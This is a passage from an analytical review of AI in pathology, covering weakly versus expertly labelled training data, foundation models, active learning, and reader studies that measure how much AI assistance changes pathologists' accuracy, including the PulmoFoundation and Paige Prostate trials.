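The weak labels may explain little of this result. The hospital's training set was about 25 times as large and included slides from other laboratories. Its test slides also included frozen sections and tissue from patients who had already had chemotherapy, both of which can be hard to read. A clean comparison would use the same slides to train two models, one with outlines and one without. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can't have both varied slides and detailed labels should choose varied slides, at least for deciding whether a slide contains cancer.

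The archive diagnoses contained mistakes too. Specialists reviewed the lymph-node model's errors and found that the label was wrong on 23 slides, often because the scanned slice didn't contain the tumour described in the report. Correcting these labels raised the AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. However, the specialists only checked slides where the model and the label disagreed, so every correction favoured the model, and they would have missed any slide where both were wrong.

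Weak supervision still takes experts' time. The hospital stored its prostate and breast diagnoses in structured fields that a computer could search, but a skin pathologist had to read the free-text skin reports and assign each label by hand. According to *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*, most hospitals' reporting systems are unstructured, and Campanella and colleagues' models had only two classes, cancer and no cancer.

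Detailed annotations may help more with grading than with detection. In its review of earlier work on Gleason grading, *Combining weakly and strongly supervised learning improves strong supervision* lists a kappa of 0.44 for a weakly supervised model and 0.62 for a model trained on 1,631 slides with detailed annotations. This is only weak evidence, because the two models come from separate studies.

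### What a foundation model learns without labels

In Campanella and colleagues' method, the network has to learn from the same diagnoses both what tissue looks like and which appearances mean cancer. A foundation model learns what tissue looks like from unlabelled slides, so it needs labels only to learn which appearances mean cancer. Xiong, Chen and Sung (2025), in *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model*, divide these systems into a feature extractor, which turns each tile into a list of numbers, and an aggregator, which combines the tiles to classify the slide.

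Many feature extractors are trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels from pathologists. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, which receive different views of the same tile, perhaps cropped or recoloured. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, while the teacher's settings slowly follow the student's. The outputs can match only if the student picks up features that survive the cropping and recolouring, such as the shape of a gland.

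In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model improves with training on more unlabelled slides. They continued training Virchow2, a foundation model for many cancers, on 88 million unlabelled tiles from about 40,000 lung slides. On lung biopsies, the extra training raised the AUC for naming the type of cancer from 0.866 to 0.877. The AUC for predicting the result of a protein stain called CK5/6 from the ordinary pink and purple slide rose from 0.858 to 0.898, though on only 122 biopsies. Both models had a perfect AUC of 1.000 for telling a primary lung cancer from one that had spread from elsewhere on the hospital's own slides.

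These gains needed no new expert marks, but they are modest, and all the tasks concern a whole slide or patient. Foundation models have more trouble with single cells. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) cites earlier F1 scores of 0.733 and 0.787 for two foundation models that detected mitotic figures (dividing cells) on different test sets. F1 combines the share of mitotic figures a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. An F1 of 0.787 could mean that the model misses about a fifth of the dividing cells and that about a fifth of the cells it marks aren't dividing.

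### What experts added to a PD-L1 model

Badve, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust between AI and pathologists*, measured a foundation model's performance before and after experts helped to tune it. The model scores stomach cancers for PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours to evade the immune system. The combined positive score is

100 × (PD-L1-positive tumour cells + PD-L1-positive immune cells) / all living tumour cells

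and doctors use a cut-off of 5 in deciding who can have immunotherapy. Pathologists often disagree about the score.

The starting model had been trained on unlabelled data and 1.4 million hand-made annotations from several organs. On 55 stomach biopsies, it agreed with a consensus of two pathologists about the cut-off in 45 (81.8%). Three specialists then examined 31 regions where its output was ambiguous, each from a different biopsy. They classified every cell independently, discussed their differences in person, and wrote rules for problems such as overlapping cells and faint staining. Other pathologists followed these rules to annotate 212 more biopsies, which contained 406,867 cells. After retraining, the model agreed with the consensus on 53 of the same 55 biopsies (96.4%), and kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.91.

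That is a large gain, although 55 biopsies leave a wide margin of error. It may have come from the rules, the many additional stomach labels, or both. Separating their effects would take a second model trained on the same biopsies without the rules. On another 97 biopsies, scored by 12 specialists, the tuned model again beat the original, but its kappa with the specialists was only 0.46. The specialists' kappa with one another was 0.39, so the model could hardly have agreed closely with all of them.

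Eleven pathologists scored 35 difficult regions through a microscope with many eyepieces. They worked by eye on the first day, then scored the same regions on the second day with the model's cell markings laid over the view. The share of regions that all 11 placed on the same side of the cut-off rose from 43% to 69%, and agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 77% to 91%.

Agreement does not establish accuracy, because eleven people who all copied the model's output would agree even when it was wrong. The group's median score was above the cut-off in 15 regions without the model and 26 with it. There was no reference standard, so it is unclear which count was closer to the truth.

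The cell counts show where the extra positives came from.

| Average count per region | By eye | With the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PD-L1-negative tumour cells | 361.9 | 905.7 |
| PD-L1-positive tumour cells | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| PD-L1-positive immune cells | 23.9 | 117.5 |

Putting these averages into the formula gives a score of 9.5 by eye and 14.6 with the model. If the count of positive immune cells had stayed at 23.9 while the others rose, the score would have dropped to 4.5, just below the cut-off. The increase therefore depends entirely on the higher count of positive immune cells, and all 11 pathologists said PD-L1 is hard to judge on cells other than tumour cells. They surely undercounted by eye, since few people can estimate 900 cells accurately. But if the model marks too many immune cells as positive, it could have inflated all 11 pathologists' counts.

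The unaided scoring always came first, and nobody scored the regions with the untuned model. Agreement may therefore have risen because of the overlay itself or a second look at the same tissue, rather than the experts' tuning. Several of the study's authors work for Mindpeak, which developed the model, or for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells immunotherapy.

In lung cancer, *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* found excellent agreement among pathologists but lower agreement between the pathologists and two commercial programs. If the pathologists had scored with one of the programs on screen, they might have agreed with each other just as closely but given different scores.

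### The labelling loop

Active learning automates the choice of ambiguous regions, which Badve and colleagues made themselves. The model drafts labels, the software selects those with the lowest model confidence, a pathologist corrects them, and the model is retrained. *SpatialFinder* describes a version for cell nuclei. The software compares each nucleus with written terms such as "tumor cell" and uses the closest match as the draft label. A pathologist then looks for wrong or uncertain labels and corrects a small subset.

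A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives class k a probability of pₖ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

In a hypothetical example, a model has to sort nuclei into plasma cells, lymphocytes and everything else. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class, and it peaks at 1.58 when the model gives all three classes the same probability.

| Nucleus | Plasma cell | Lymphocyte | Other | Entropy |
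| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

If a pathologist has time to label only two nuclei, the entropy rule selects A and B. Labelling B is useful because it sits on the border between two classes the model needs to separate. Nucleus A may be too crushed or blurred for anyone to identify, in which case the effort is wasted. If nucleus E is really a plasma cell, the entropy rule won't select it for review, and the mistake will be missed.

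Suppose the model drafts labels for 10,000 nuclei, of which 200 are plasma cells. It misses 60 of them and mislabels 90 other nuclei as plasma cells, making 150 errors. The pathologist reviews the 300 nuclei with the highest entropy. These include 100 of the errors, of which the pathologist corrects 95. A random 300 would have included only four or five errors. The developer retrains the model on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats until accuracy on a separate test set stops improving.

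The model was fairly confident in the other 50 errors, and their effect depends on what the developer does with the 9,700 drafts nobody reviewed. Leaving these drafts out of the training data does no harm, but it doesn't correct the errors either. Using them as labels, known as pseudo-labelling, trains the model on its own mistakes. Spot checks won't help much, since a random sample of 200 unreviewed nuclei would contain about one error.

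### nuclei.io

Huang, Yang and colleagues built a program called nuclei.io around this loop and described it in *A pathologist–AI collaboration framework for enhancing diagnostic accuracies and efficiencies* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2024). The program starts with a basic ability to tell cell types apart by their nuclei and adapts to the pathologist using it. The developers wanted it to adapt because pathologists differ in what they consider a typical example of a cell type (Stanford Medicine, 2024).

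Huang and colleagues tested the program in two crossover studies. In one, pathologists looked for plasma cells in biopsies of the womb lining, where these cells are a sign of chronic endometritis, an inflammation that can affect fertility. Plasma cells are small, round and blue, and lie among thousands of similar-looking cells, according to the Stanford Daily's *AI meets pathology*. In the other study, pathologists looked for colorectal cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Huang and colleagues report that sensitivity, certainty and efficiency improved considerably in both.

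LabMedica's *Customizable AI Tool Helps Pathologists Identify Diseased Cells* reports that diagnosis time fell from 209 to 79 seconds with the tool, a 62% reduction. FMAI Hub's *Stanford’s AI Tool Nucleio.io Accelerates Pathology Disease Diagnoses by 62%* repeats a claim that pathologists were also 72% more accurate. If accuracy means the share of correct diagnoses, a 72% rise is possible only if unaided pathologists were right less than about 58% of the time, so the claim probably refers to some other measure.

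Both studies compared reading with AI to reading without it. To find out how much the pathologists' own corrections contributed, the researchers would also have needed a group using a model that didn't adapt. A model that adapts to each user can also learn that user's mistakes. If a pathologist habitually mistakes plasma cells for lymphocytes, the corrections will train the model to do the same, and its output will then seem to confirm the pathologist's judgement.

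### Whether drafts pass on the model's mistakes

Human-in-the-loop labelling saves time because correcting a model's draft labels is quicker than labelling from scratch. However, a pathologist may accept an error in the draft that they would never have made when labelling from scratch, much as a displayed figure can bias a diagnosis towards it. The model's mistakes then remain in the expert-approved labels, and retraining on those labels reinforces the mistakes.

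In the NuCLS project, the same people labelled cells with and without an algorithm's suggestions. The suggestions changed the labels, and changed those of non-pathologists more. *Digital Registrar* made a similar comparison using text and found almost no effect on agreement. Two pathologists extracted details from cancer reports by editing a language model's drafts, then redid 196 cases without the drafts. Across 93 comparisons, their agreement with each other differed between the two conditions by an average of only 0.015 in kappa, and 72 comparisons showed no change. If the drafts had led both pathologists into the same mistakes, their agreement should have been clearly higher with the drafts than without.

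This is reassuring for copying a stage or tumour site from a report, where the answer is usually stated. Pathologists are more open to suggestion when naming a doubtful cell. The pathologists had also seen the cases before and may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

A developer can measure copying more directly by planting mistakes in the draft labels and counting how many the annotators leave uncorrected. *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, 2020) reports a test of this kind on microscope images. The experimenters changed the type of some cells, left others out and added false detections. The annotators knew that a computer had proposed the labels but not that some errors were deliberate. Missing cells are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the screen marks them.

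A fair comparison also needs reference labels that the software hasn't influenced. In *Biological data annotation via a human-augmenting AI-based labeling system*, each annotator labels 200 cells with active learning, then repeats the task with the software switched off. The researchers train one classifier on each set of labels and test both against the labels other annotators made without the software. If the software leads an annotator to make errors, those errors lower the score of the classifier trained on the assisted labels.

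People also overlook cells when they label a slide from scratch. *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (2020) compares two sets of labels for the same collection of dividing cells and found considerable variability in pathologists' labels. It suggests using an algorithm to find candidates that the experts missed. The algorithm needs high sensitivity, and a pathologist can reject its false positives. An expert could label the slide unaided before seeing the extra candidates, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the copying of the algorithm's suggestions.

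Blind review can also help when a model seems to have found a mistake in the labels. In *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*, two pathologists reviewed the test slides the model had misclassified. They did so blindly, so they couldn't defer to the earlier answer, and a third pathologist joined them for difficult cases. But as with the lymph-node slides in New York, the review covered only the model's apparent errors, so corrections could only improve its score. Adding a random sample of slides where the model and the label agreed would have made the check fairer.

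### Where expert labels pay

For a yes-or-no question about a common cancer, diagnoses from an archive can be enough to train a model, but an archive holds few examples of a rare disease. Campanella and colleagues had 2,402 cancer slides among the 12,132 prostate slides from their own hospital. If a disease appears on one slide in 1,000, a hospital would need 2.4 million slides to collect as many examples. Detailed marks help a model learn more from each slide, and a foundation model reduces how many slides the developer needs. But if the slides come from only five patients, neither method adds examples from other patients.

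The case for expert labelling is stronger for fine cell classes, because a diagnosis for the whole slide doesn't identify the cells that matter. These classes can also need a lot of labelling. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, 33 pathologists labelled 393,565 tumour cells for Lunit SCOPE PD-L1, a commercial program. Where a stain can identify the cell, it often provides better labels than a person does. The immune-cell detector in *AI-powered immune profiling from histopathology slides for chemo-radiotherapy outcome prediction* was trained on 2.28 million cells labelled by immunofluorescence, a technique that makes chosen proteins glow. Pathologists' time is then better spent on cells that no stain can identify.

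Changing the scanner or laboratory also lowers accuracy. When Campanella and colleagues rescanned 1,274 of their prostate test slides on another manufacturer's scanner, the AUC fell by three percentage points. It fell by six points on 12,727 slides from other laboratories, mostly because of extra false alarms, although many of these slides were difficult cases sent for a second opinion. Foundation models have the same problem. Guo and colleagues' lung model had an AUC of 0.970 for telling benign from malignant biopsies at its home hospital and 0.916 at another.

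A new scanner doesn't necessarily require new expert labels, because a rescanned slide keeps its diagnosis and can go straight back into training. But a new stain, such as one for PD-L1, does require them, because a diagnosis of stomach cancer doesn't show which cells carry that protein.

A hospital that buys a finished model will probably get the most from expert labels by using them to test the model on its own slides. The test can be fairly small, but a very small one gives an imprecise result. Even with 100 local cancers, a model that detects 97 could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

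## Whether pathologists read more accurately with AI

A test on a hospital's own slides measures how accurate the model is by itself. But a pathologist signs the report and may ignore a correct output or accept a wrong one, so assisted reading needs its own measure. The assistance gain compares the same readers on the same cases:

assistance gain = accuracy with AI − accuracy without AI

If pathologists are right in 80% of cases without AI and 88% with it, accuracy rises by eight percentage points and errors fall by 40%, from 20 to 12 per 100 cases. It helps to look at both measures, because a small gain in accuracy can be a large reduction in errors. For example, a rise from 96% to 98% is only two points but halves the errors.

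An overall gain can hide a rise in sensitivity at the expense of specificity, so studies of cancer detection usually give both.

### The PulmoFoundation trial

The 2026 preprint by Guo and colleagues also describes a randomised crossover trial of their lung model, PulmoFoundation, at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. Eight pathologists took part, four with more than five years' experience in chest pathology and four with less. Each read 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, with a four-week break in between. Half of each experience group read with AI first.

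The cases covered four tasks:

- deciding whether a cancer in a biopsy began in the lung or spread there from another organ
- telling benign from malignant tissue in frozen sections, which staff freeze and cut during an operation so that the surgeon can decide how much to remove
- telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two common lung cancers that need different drugs, in surgical specimens
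- naming the organ where a tumour in a surgical specimen began (lung, bowel, breast, kidney or liver)

When the pathologists read with AI, the screen showed the model's diagnosis but no probability or marked region to support it. They had no time limit, but they had only slides with the standard pink and purple stain.

| Task | Cases | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
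| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer or spread from elsewhere | 129 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 9.6 | 47% |
| Benign or malignant (frozen sections) | 99 | 76.8% | 88.0% | 11.2 | 48% |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous | 270 | 90.1% | 95.1% | 5.0 | 50% |
| Organ of origin | 160 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 11.7 | 54% |
| All tasks | 658 | 83.2% | 91.7% | 8.5 | 50% |

The accuracy gain in percentage points varies a lot between tasks, but the share of errors removed stays close to half. The same pattern holds across experience levels. The junior pathologists gained 12.5 points (from about 76% to 88%) and the seniors 4.4 points (from about 91% to 95%), but each group made roughly half as many errors with AI as without it. So the juniors' larger gain mostly reflects their lower starting point. Even with AI, they were slightly less accurate than the seniors were without it. All eight pathologists improved,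 by between 2.3 and 14.7 points.

The median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. For frozen sections, where the surgeon is waiting, it fell from 104 to 84 seconds. However, PulmoFoundation took a median of 84 seconds to process one scanned frozen section, and the trial's frozen-section cases averaged more than two slides each. The surgeon would therefore get a faster answer only if this processing overlapped with other work.

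Agreement among the pathologists also rose, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, going from 0.55 to 0.76. Some of that increase probably comes from pathologists copying the label on screen, since 93% of the final diagnoses matched it. Unlike the PD-L1 microscope study, this trial had a reference standard, so it is clear that accuracy rose too.

Each pathologist saw every case twice and might have remembered some of them the second time. In the first half of the trial, when nobody had seen the cases before, the four pathologists who started with AI averaged about 92%, and the four who started without it averaged about 82%. Memory can't explain that gap, but the group that started with AI was also about two points better at reading without AI, which explains part of it.

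Guo and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 2.31 for a correct diagnosis with AI (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 2.51). The interval is narrow because the main analysis treats each of the 5,264 pairings of a pathologist with a case as a separate unit. But those readings came from only eight pathologists at one hospital. Pathologists elsewhere might respond quite differently to AI, and the interval doesn't account for that.

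### The model alone was more accurate

The abstract gives the pathologists' accuracy but not the model's. The label on screen was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Eight pathologists read each case, so the model was wrong in 15 of 658 cases, an accuracy of 97.7%. The best pathologist reached 96.5% with AI, so no pathologist in the trial matched the model's accuracy or achieved complementarity.

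The extended tables contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened to each kind of reading.

| | Pathologist right without AI | Pathologist wrong without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 4,347 readings, of which 20 became wrong with AI | 797 readings, of which 473 became right with AI |
| Model wrong | 34 readings, of which 12 became wrong with AI | 86 readings, of which 4 became right with AI |

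The pathologists made 438 errors with AI, and in 344 of them the model had shown the correct label. In 324 of those 344, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI and did not accept the correction. Pathologists in this trial lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, partly because few of the model's labels were wrong. Over-reliance on AI nevertheless gets more attention.

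When the model's label was wrong, the pathologists' final answer matched it in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the model's error, but the figure overstates the model's influence because the pathologist had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93 readings. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so any wrong answer in those tasks matched a wrong label.

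A better measure counts only the readings that pathologists got right without AI. With AI, they switched to a wrong answer in 12 of the 34 readings where the model was wrong (35%), but in only 20 of the 4,347 where it was right (0.5%). The model's wrong label is the most likely reason for the difference, although these cases were also difficult, and some pathologists would probably have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. The 35% figure is also imprecise. Even if the 34 readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%, and they aren't independent because they come from the same few cases.

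All 15 of the model's errors were among the 242 cases where it was least confident. The pathologists didn't know which cases these were, because the screen showed no probabilities. A warning on those cases might have prevented some of the 12 lost answers. But the model was right in 227 of the 242, so a warning that made pathologists distrust all of them could easily have done more harm than good.

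### Whether the choice of cases favoured the model

Guo and colleagues deliberately chose difficult frozen sections for the trial, from cases whose original reports contained uncertain wording such as "suspicious for malignancy". This lowers the pathologists' unaided accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily make the task harder for a model. In an earlier test on such cases, PulmoFoundation and four other foundation models all had AUCs of at least 0.999. PulmoFoundation's AUC was lower, at 0.986, on a more general set of frozen sections from the same hospital.

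Oddly, all five models did almost perfectly on the cases that had troubled pathologists. The models may detect something real that freezing makes hard for people to see. Or the benign and malignant slides may have differed in some incidental way, such as how the laboratory prepared or scanned them. Testing the models on doubtful cases from another hospital would help distinguish between these explanations.

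Case selection probably mattered less in the task of telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. Its 270 cases match the hospital's separate series of consecutive patients in number and mix, and they showed the smallest gain, at five points. That gain may be a better guide to ordinary work than the overall gain of 8.5 points, although this task was also the easiest for the pathologists.

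The model also had an advantage at Nanfang Hospital because the hospital supplied many of the slides used to develop it. Its AUC for distinguishing primary from metastatic lung cancer in surgical specimens was 0.989 there, but 0.902 and 0.869 at two other hospitals. A less accurate model would give pathologists fewer good corrections and more bad ones.

The readers in the comparison also had no immunohistochemical stains, although the reference diagnoses drew on them where the slide alone was unclear. In practice, a pathologist who can't tell adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma will usually order stains such as TTF-1 and p40, so some of the errors that AI corrected would never have reached a patient's report. For these cases, the software may be more useful for reducing the number of stains ordered than for preventing wrong diagnoses.

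The model's developers were closely involved in testing it. Six of the eight readers are also authors of the preprint, and one of them helped to design the study, analysed the results and wrote the first draft. Guo and colleagues say the readers did not know the study's hypotheses or how the model had been developed, which is hard to reconcile with those roles. A reader who wants the model to succeed could easily follow its label more often or read less carefully without it. The published results don't identify the two readers who were not authors, so nobody can check whether they improved as much as the other six.

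### When the assisted reading comes straight after the unaided one

A crossover trial takes months, so many researchers use second reads instead. In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023), 18 pathologists, only two of whom specialised in urological pathology, read 610 prostate biopsy slides from 218 institutions. They diagnosed each slide or deferred the diagnosis, then immediately read it again with the output of the AI software Paige Prostate.

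Sensitivity and specificity improved across all cancer grades and tumour sizes. The FDA's account of the authorisation study is less favourable and reports no effect on benign slides. It covers two fewer pathologists and 83 fewer slides, so the FDA may have analysed only part of the data, for example by leaving out the two specialists.

The design's weakness is that the assisted reading is also a second look, and a pathologist who examines a slide again may notice a small focus of cancer without help. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a second group that looked twice without AI. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* attributes the corrections to the software because it had classified all of those slides correctly. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because if software is right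 on 97% of slides, about 97% of the corrections that people make unprompted will also fall on slides it got right.

Pathologists may also be less careful in the first reading because they know that help is coming. But people who have just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it, which would make the gain look smaller. The second look and a less careful first reading both exaggerate the gain, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than measured. Paige also had a direct commercial interest in the result, since the study led to the first US authorisation of an AI system in pathology.

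Frei and colleagues used the same order when they tested how well pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells. The 69 pathologists first estimated by eye, then saw the ten regions again with tumour and non-tumour cells highlighted and the software's percentage displayed. The standard deviation of their estimates around the hand counts fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the hand count, the share that are off by more than ten points drops from 31% to about 8%.

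The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all readers give the same figures, rose from 0.80 to 0.93. Average confidence rose from 3.67 to 4.17 on a five-point scale.

Looking a second time probably explains little of the improvement, because people are poor at counting hundreds of cells by eye however often they try. The larger doubt is whether the pathologists judged the software's percentage or just copied it. They still improved when it was slightly wrong, but ten regions with mostly good predictions can't show what they would do with a very bad prediction. The Swiss National Science Foundation, a public body, funded the work.

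A similar study of stomach biopsies found almost no gain. Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy*, had five pathologists read 199 tissue samples, of which 100 were malignant or suspicious. With AI, sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0% and specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%. The pathologists made five more correct detections in 500 readings of malignant or suspicious samples, and raised two more false alarms in 495 readings of the other samples.

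Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so even in this small study, a gain near PulmoFoundation's 8.5 points looks very unlikely for these readers and samples. Taniyama and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of cases and are running a larger study with eight pathologists and more than 700 samples. That study could show that a one-point gain is real, though the gain would still be small.

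The software offered three overlays, and the pathologists could switch between them. The most sensitive one marked 98% of the cancers but also about a fifth of the benign samples. The strictest marked no benign samples, a specificity of 100%, so its marks reliably indicated cancer. But it left eight of the 98 cancers unmarked, even at high magnification. The paper's claim that an unmarked sample contains no cancer is therefore wrong, and a pathologist who relied on it would have missed those eight cancers.

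At least one author is affiliated with Evident, which makes the scanner used in the study, although the paper declares no competing interests. Taniyama and colleagues also tuned the software's thresholds on samples from the hospital that supplied the test cases. Both would tend to make the software look better, so the finding that the gain was small is more convincing.

### Blood cells

In laboratory medicine, technologists do much of the sorting of white blood cells on a smear. *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers improves the efficiency* reports a study in which ten technologists from hospitals in Beijing and Shenzhen sorted cell images from the Mindray MC-100i, an automated analyser that proposes a class for each cell. The researchers then shuffled the images, removed the proposed classes and had the same technologists sort the cells again.

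Here the assisted round came first, which reverses the likely bias. The researchers argue that shuffling the order prevents the first round from affecting the second. Shuffling stops people from recalling an answer by its position, but not from using what they have learned. A technologist who has just seen the analyser's classes for a whole library of cells may then sort them better without AI, which would make the gain from AI look smaller than it is. Randomising which round comes first, as in the PulmoFoundation trial, would spread such effects across both conditions.

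*Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* compared the same analyser with 15 experts in blood-cell morphology on 104 smears. The AI came second overall, with 95.97% of cells correct, but fifth on abnormal types, with 91.38%. It tended to place ambiguous cells at an earlier stage of development than the experts did, and it didn't use the rest of the smear as context. None of the experts read with AI, so the study doesn't measure how much AI assistance improves accuracy. But the results suggest that help with routine cells could benefit most morphologists, while the best may gain little from help with abnormal cells, which often matter more to the diagnosis.

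### What predicts a gain

How often pathologists are wrong without AI seems to best predict how much it improves their reading. In the PulmoFoundation trial, accuracy rose by about ten points or more on the tasks where it was below 80% without AI, compared with five points on the task where it started at 90%. The stomach pathologists started at 92% sensitivity and gained one point.

Researchers can also remove the room for improvement through their choice of slides. *AI for pathologists* used a commercial program, developed and trained by Visiopharm, on 172 lymph-node slides. The researchers excluded slides with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or an equivocal diagnosis. They report better efficiency and preserved accuracy, which is roughly what one would expect without the slides most likely to cause mistakes. This doesn't mean that the program can't help with difficult slides.

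Case difficulty should predict gains for the same reason, but it is hard to measure fairly. Guo and colleagues sorted cases by how many of the eight pathologists had been right without AI. With AI, accuracy rose by 19.6 points in the hardest third and by 5.9 in the middle third, and fell by 0.1 in the easiest. But this method exaggerates the gain on hard cases, because some cases fall in the hardest third by chance and would look easier on a second reading even without AI.

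If every case were equally hard and each pathologist were right 80% of the time, the third of cases with the most errors would show an accuracy of about 65% by chance alone. On a second reading without AI, the same cases would average 80%, an apparent gain of 15 points. Real cases differ in difficulty, so this effect was surely smaller in the trial, but some of the 19.6 points must come from it.

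The size of the tumour is a better guide to difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how well the readers did. Taniyama and colleagues separated out 17 of 59 stomach cancers, all of two common types, in which cancer filled less than 30% of the tissue. Most of the missed cancers were in that group, and it was also where sensitivity improved with AI. The researchers chose the two types after the test, so the result needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because a mark on the screen is most useful when there is little cancer to see.

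The accuracy of the model matters too, and the PulmoFoundation figures help to show how much. Leaving aside answers that change for unrelated reasons,

gain = (M × c) − (R × l)

where M is the share of readings in which only the model is right, c is how often the reader then switches to the right answer, R is the share in which only the reader is right, and l is how often the reader then gives up the right answer. In the trial, M was 15.1% and c was 59%, which adds 9.0 points. R was only 0.6% and l was 35%, which subtracts 0.2 points. (Other changes of mind account for the remaining difference from 8.5.)

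Bad advice lowered accuracy very little because the model was rarely wrong when the pathologist was right. The table below shows hypothetical cases that keep the trial's values for c and l, vary the accuracy of the model and the reader, and assume that their errors are unrelated.

| Model's accuracy | Gain for a reader who is right 75% of the time | Gain for a reader who is right 90% of the time |
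| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | +12.8 points | +4.0 points |
| 85% | +8.6 points | +0.3 points |
| 75% | +4.5 points | −3.5 points |

The same model can therefore help a trainee and harm a specialist in the same department. The numbers are only a rough guide, because pathologists and models often fail on the same cases, which reduces both the corrections and the losses, and because readers who notice that a model is often wrong will probably follow it less. A hospital can estimate M and R by running the model on cases its pathologists have already read, provided it has a sound reference standard. To estimate c and l, it has to watch its own pathologists use the software.

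## What changes when AI enters a hospital's routine

In a hospital, a pathologist who is unsure about a slide can order a stain, ask a colleague or check the patient's scans and blood tests. Pathologists in reader studies usually don't have these options. Taniyama and colleagues gave their readers no clinical information about the stomach biopsies, and the lung pathologists at Nanfang Hospital had no extra stains. AI can therefore get credit in a reader study for correcting mistakes that a hospital would have caught without it.

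### Why a gain can shrink

The choice of cases matters too. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a crossover study in which eight pathologists read breast cases with and without a model "under routine diagnostic conditions". But the study differed from routine practice because the researchers balanced the cases so that no diagnosis was much more common than another, and showed the pathologists only the standard pink and purple slides.

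Many reader studies also rely on generalists, who have more room to improve than specialists. In the Paige reader study, where most readers were generalists, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with AI, according to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*.

These effects multiply. Suppose pathologists misread 12 of every 100 difficult cases and 1 of every 100 easy ones, and AI prevents half of all mistakes. A reader study of only difficult cases would show a gain of six percentage points. In a department where a quarter of cases are difficult, pathologists misread 3.75 per 100. If they catch 60% of those mistakes by using stains and consulting colleagues before the report goes out, 1.5 per 100 remain, and AI that halves them prevents 0.75 mistakes per 100 cases.

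The gain could also be larger in routine care than in a study, for example in a hospital with overworked generalists. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* notes that non-specialists diagnose most prostate biopsies.

A fall in errors from 1.5% to 0.75% is hard to demonstrate. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial would need about 3,100 cases in each group and a sound reference standard for all of them. Hospital studies are usually smaller, and many measure agreement, speed or cost instead of accuracy. Any of these can improve while accuracy stays the same or gets worse. For example, a department that stopped ordering stains would save time and money but would probably miss more cancers.

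### Articulate Pro

In the Articulate Pro study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, specialists in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol reported 1,613 prostate biopsy cases, 1,049 of them with the AI software Paige Prostate. The researchers introduced the software in four phases. They anonymised the hospitals as A, B and C, in random order.

| Phase | Use of AI | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 564 |
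| 2 | Second read, as a short pilot | 48 |
| 3 | Second read | 397 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 604 |

Hospital C abandoned phase 3 after 11 cases, so the second-read results come from the other 386 cases, at hospitals A and B. In 21 of these (5.4%), the final report differed from the one the pathologist had locked before seeing the AI output. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%.

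Nineteen changes were to the grade and two were to the diagnosis. A board of pathologists, urologists and oncologists at each hospital reviewed the changes. The boards judged that five (1.3%) could have affected treatment.

| Locked report | Final report | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Cancer, Grade Group 1 | Patient went onto active surveillance |
| Benign | ASAP | PSA monitoring, with a lower threshold for another biopsy |
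| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Surveillance became an option, but the patient chose treatment |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Doctors more likely to offer treatment than watchful waiting |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Surveillance no longer on offer, and the patient had surgery |

The first row describes a case in which a pathologist left a tiny focus for the software to flag. This was risky because the report could have gone out as benign if the software hadn't flagged it.

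The 21 changes resulted from extra checks as well as the software. The protocol required a stain or a colleague's opinion when the software's output differed from the locked report in a way that might matter. Pathologists had to do this in 142 of the 386 cases and chose to do it in another 16. That is about 32 extra checks for every change that could have affected treatment.

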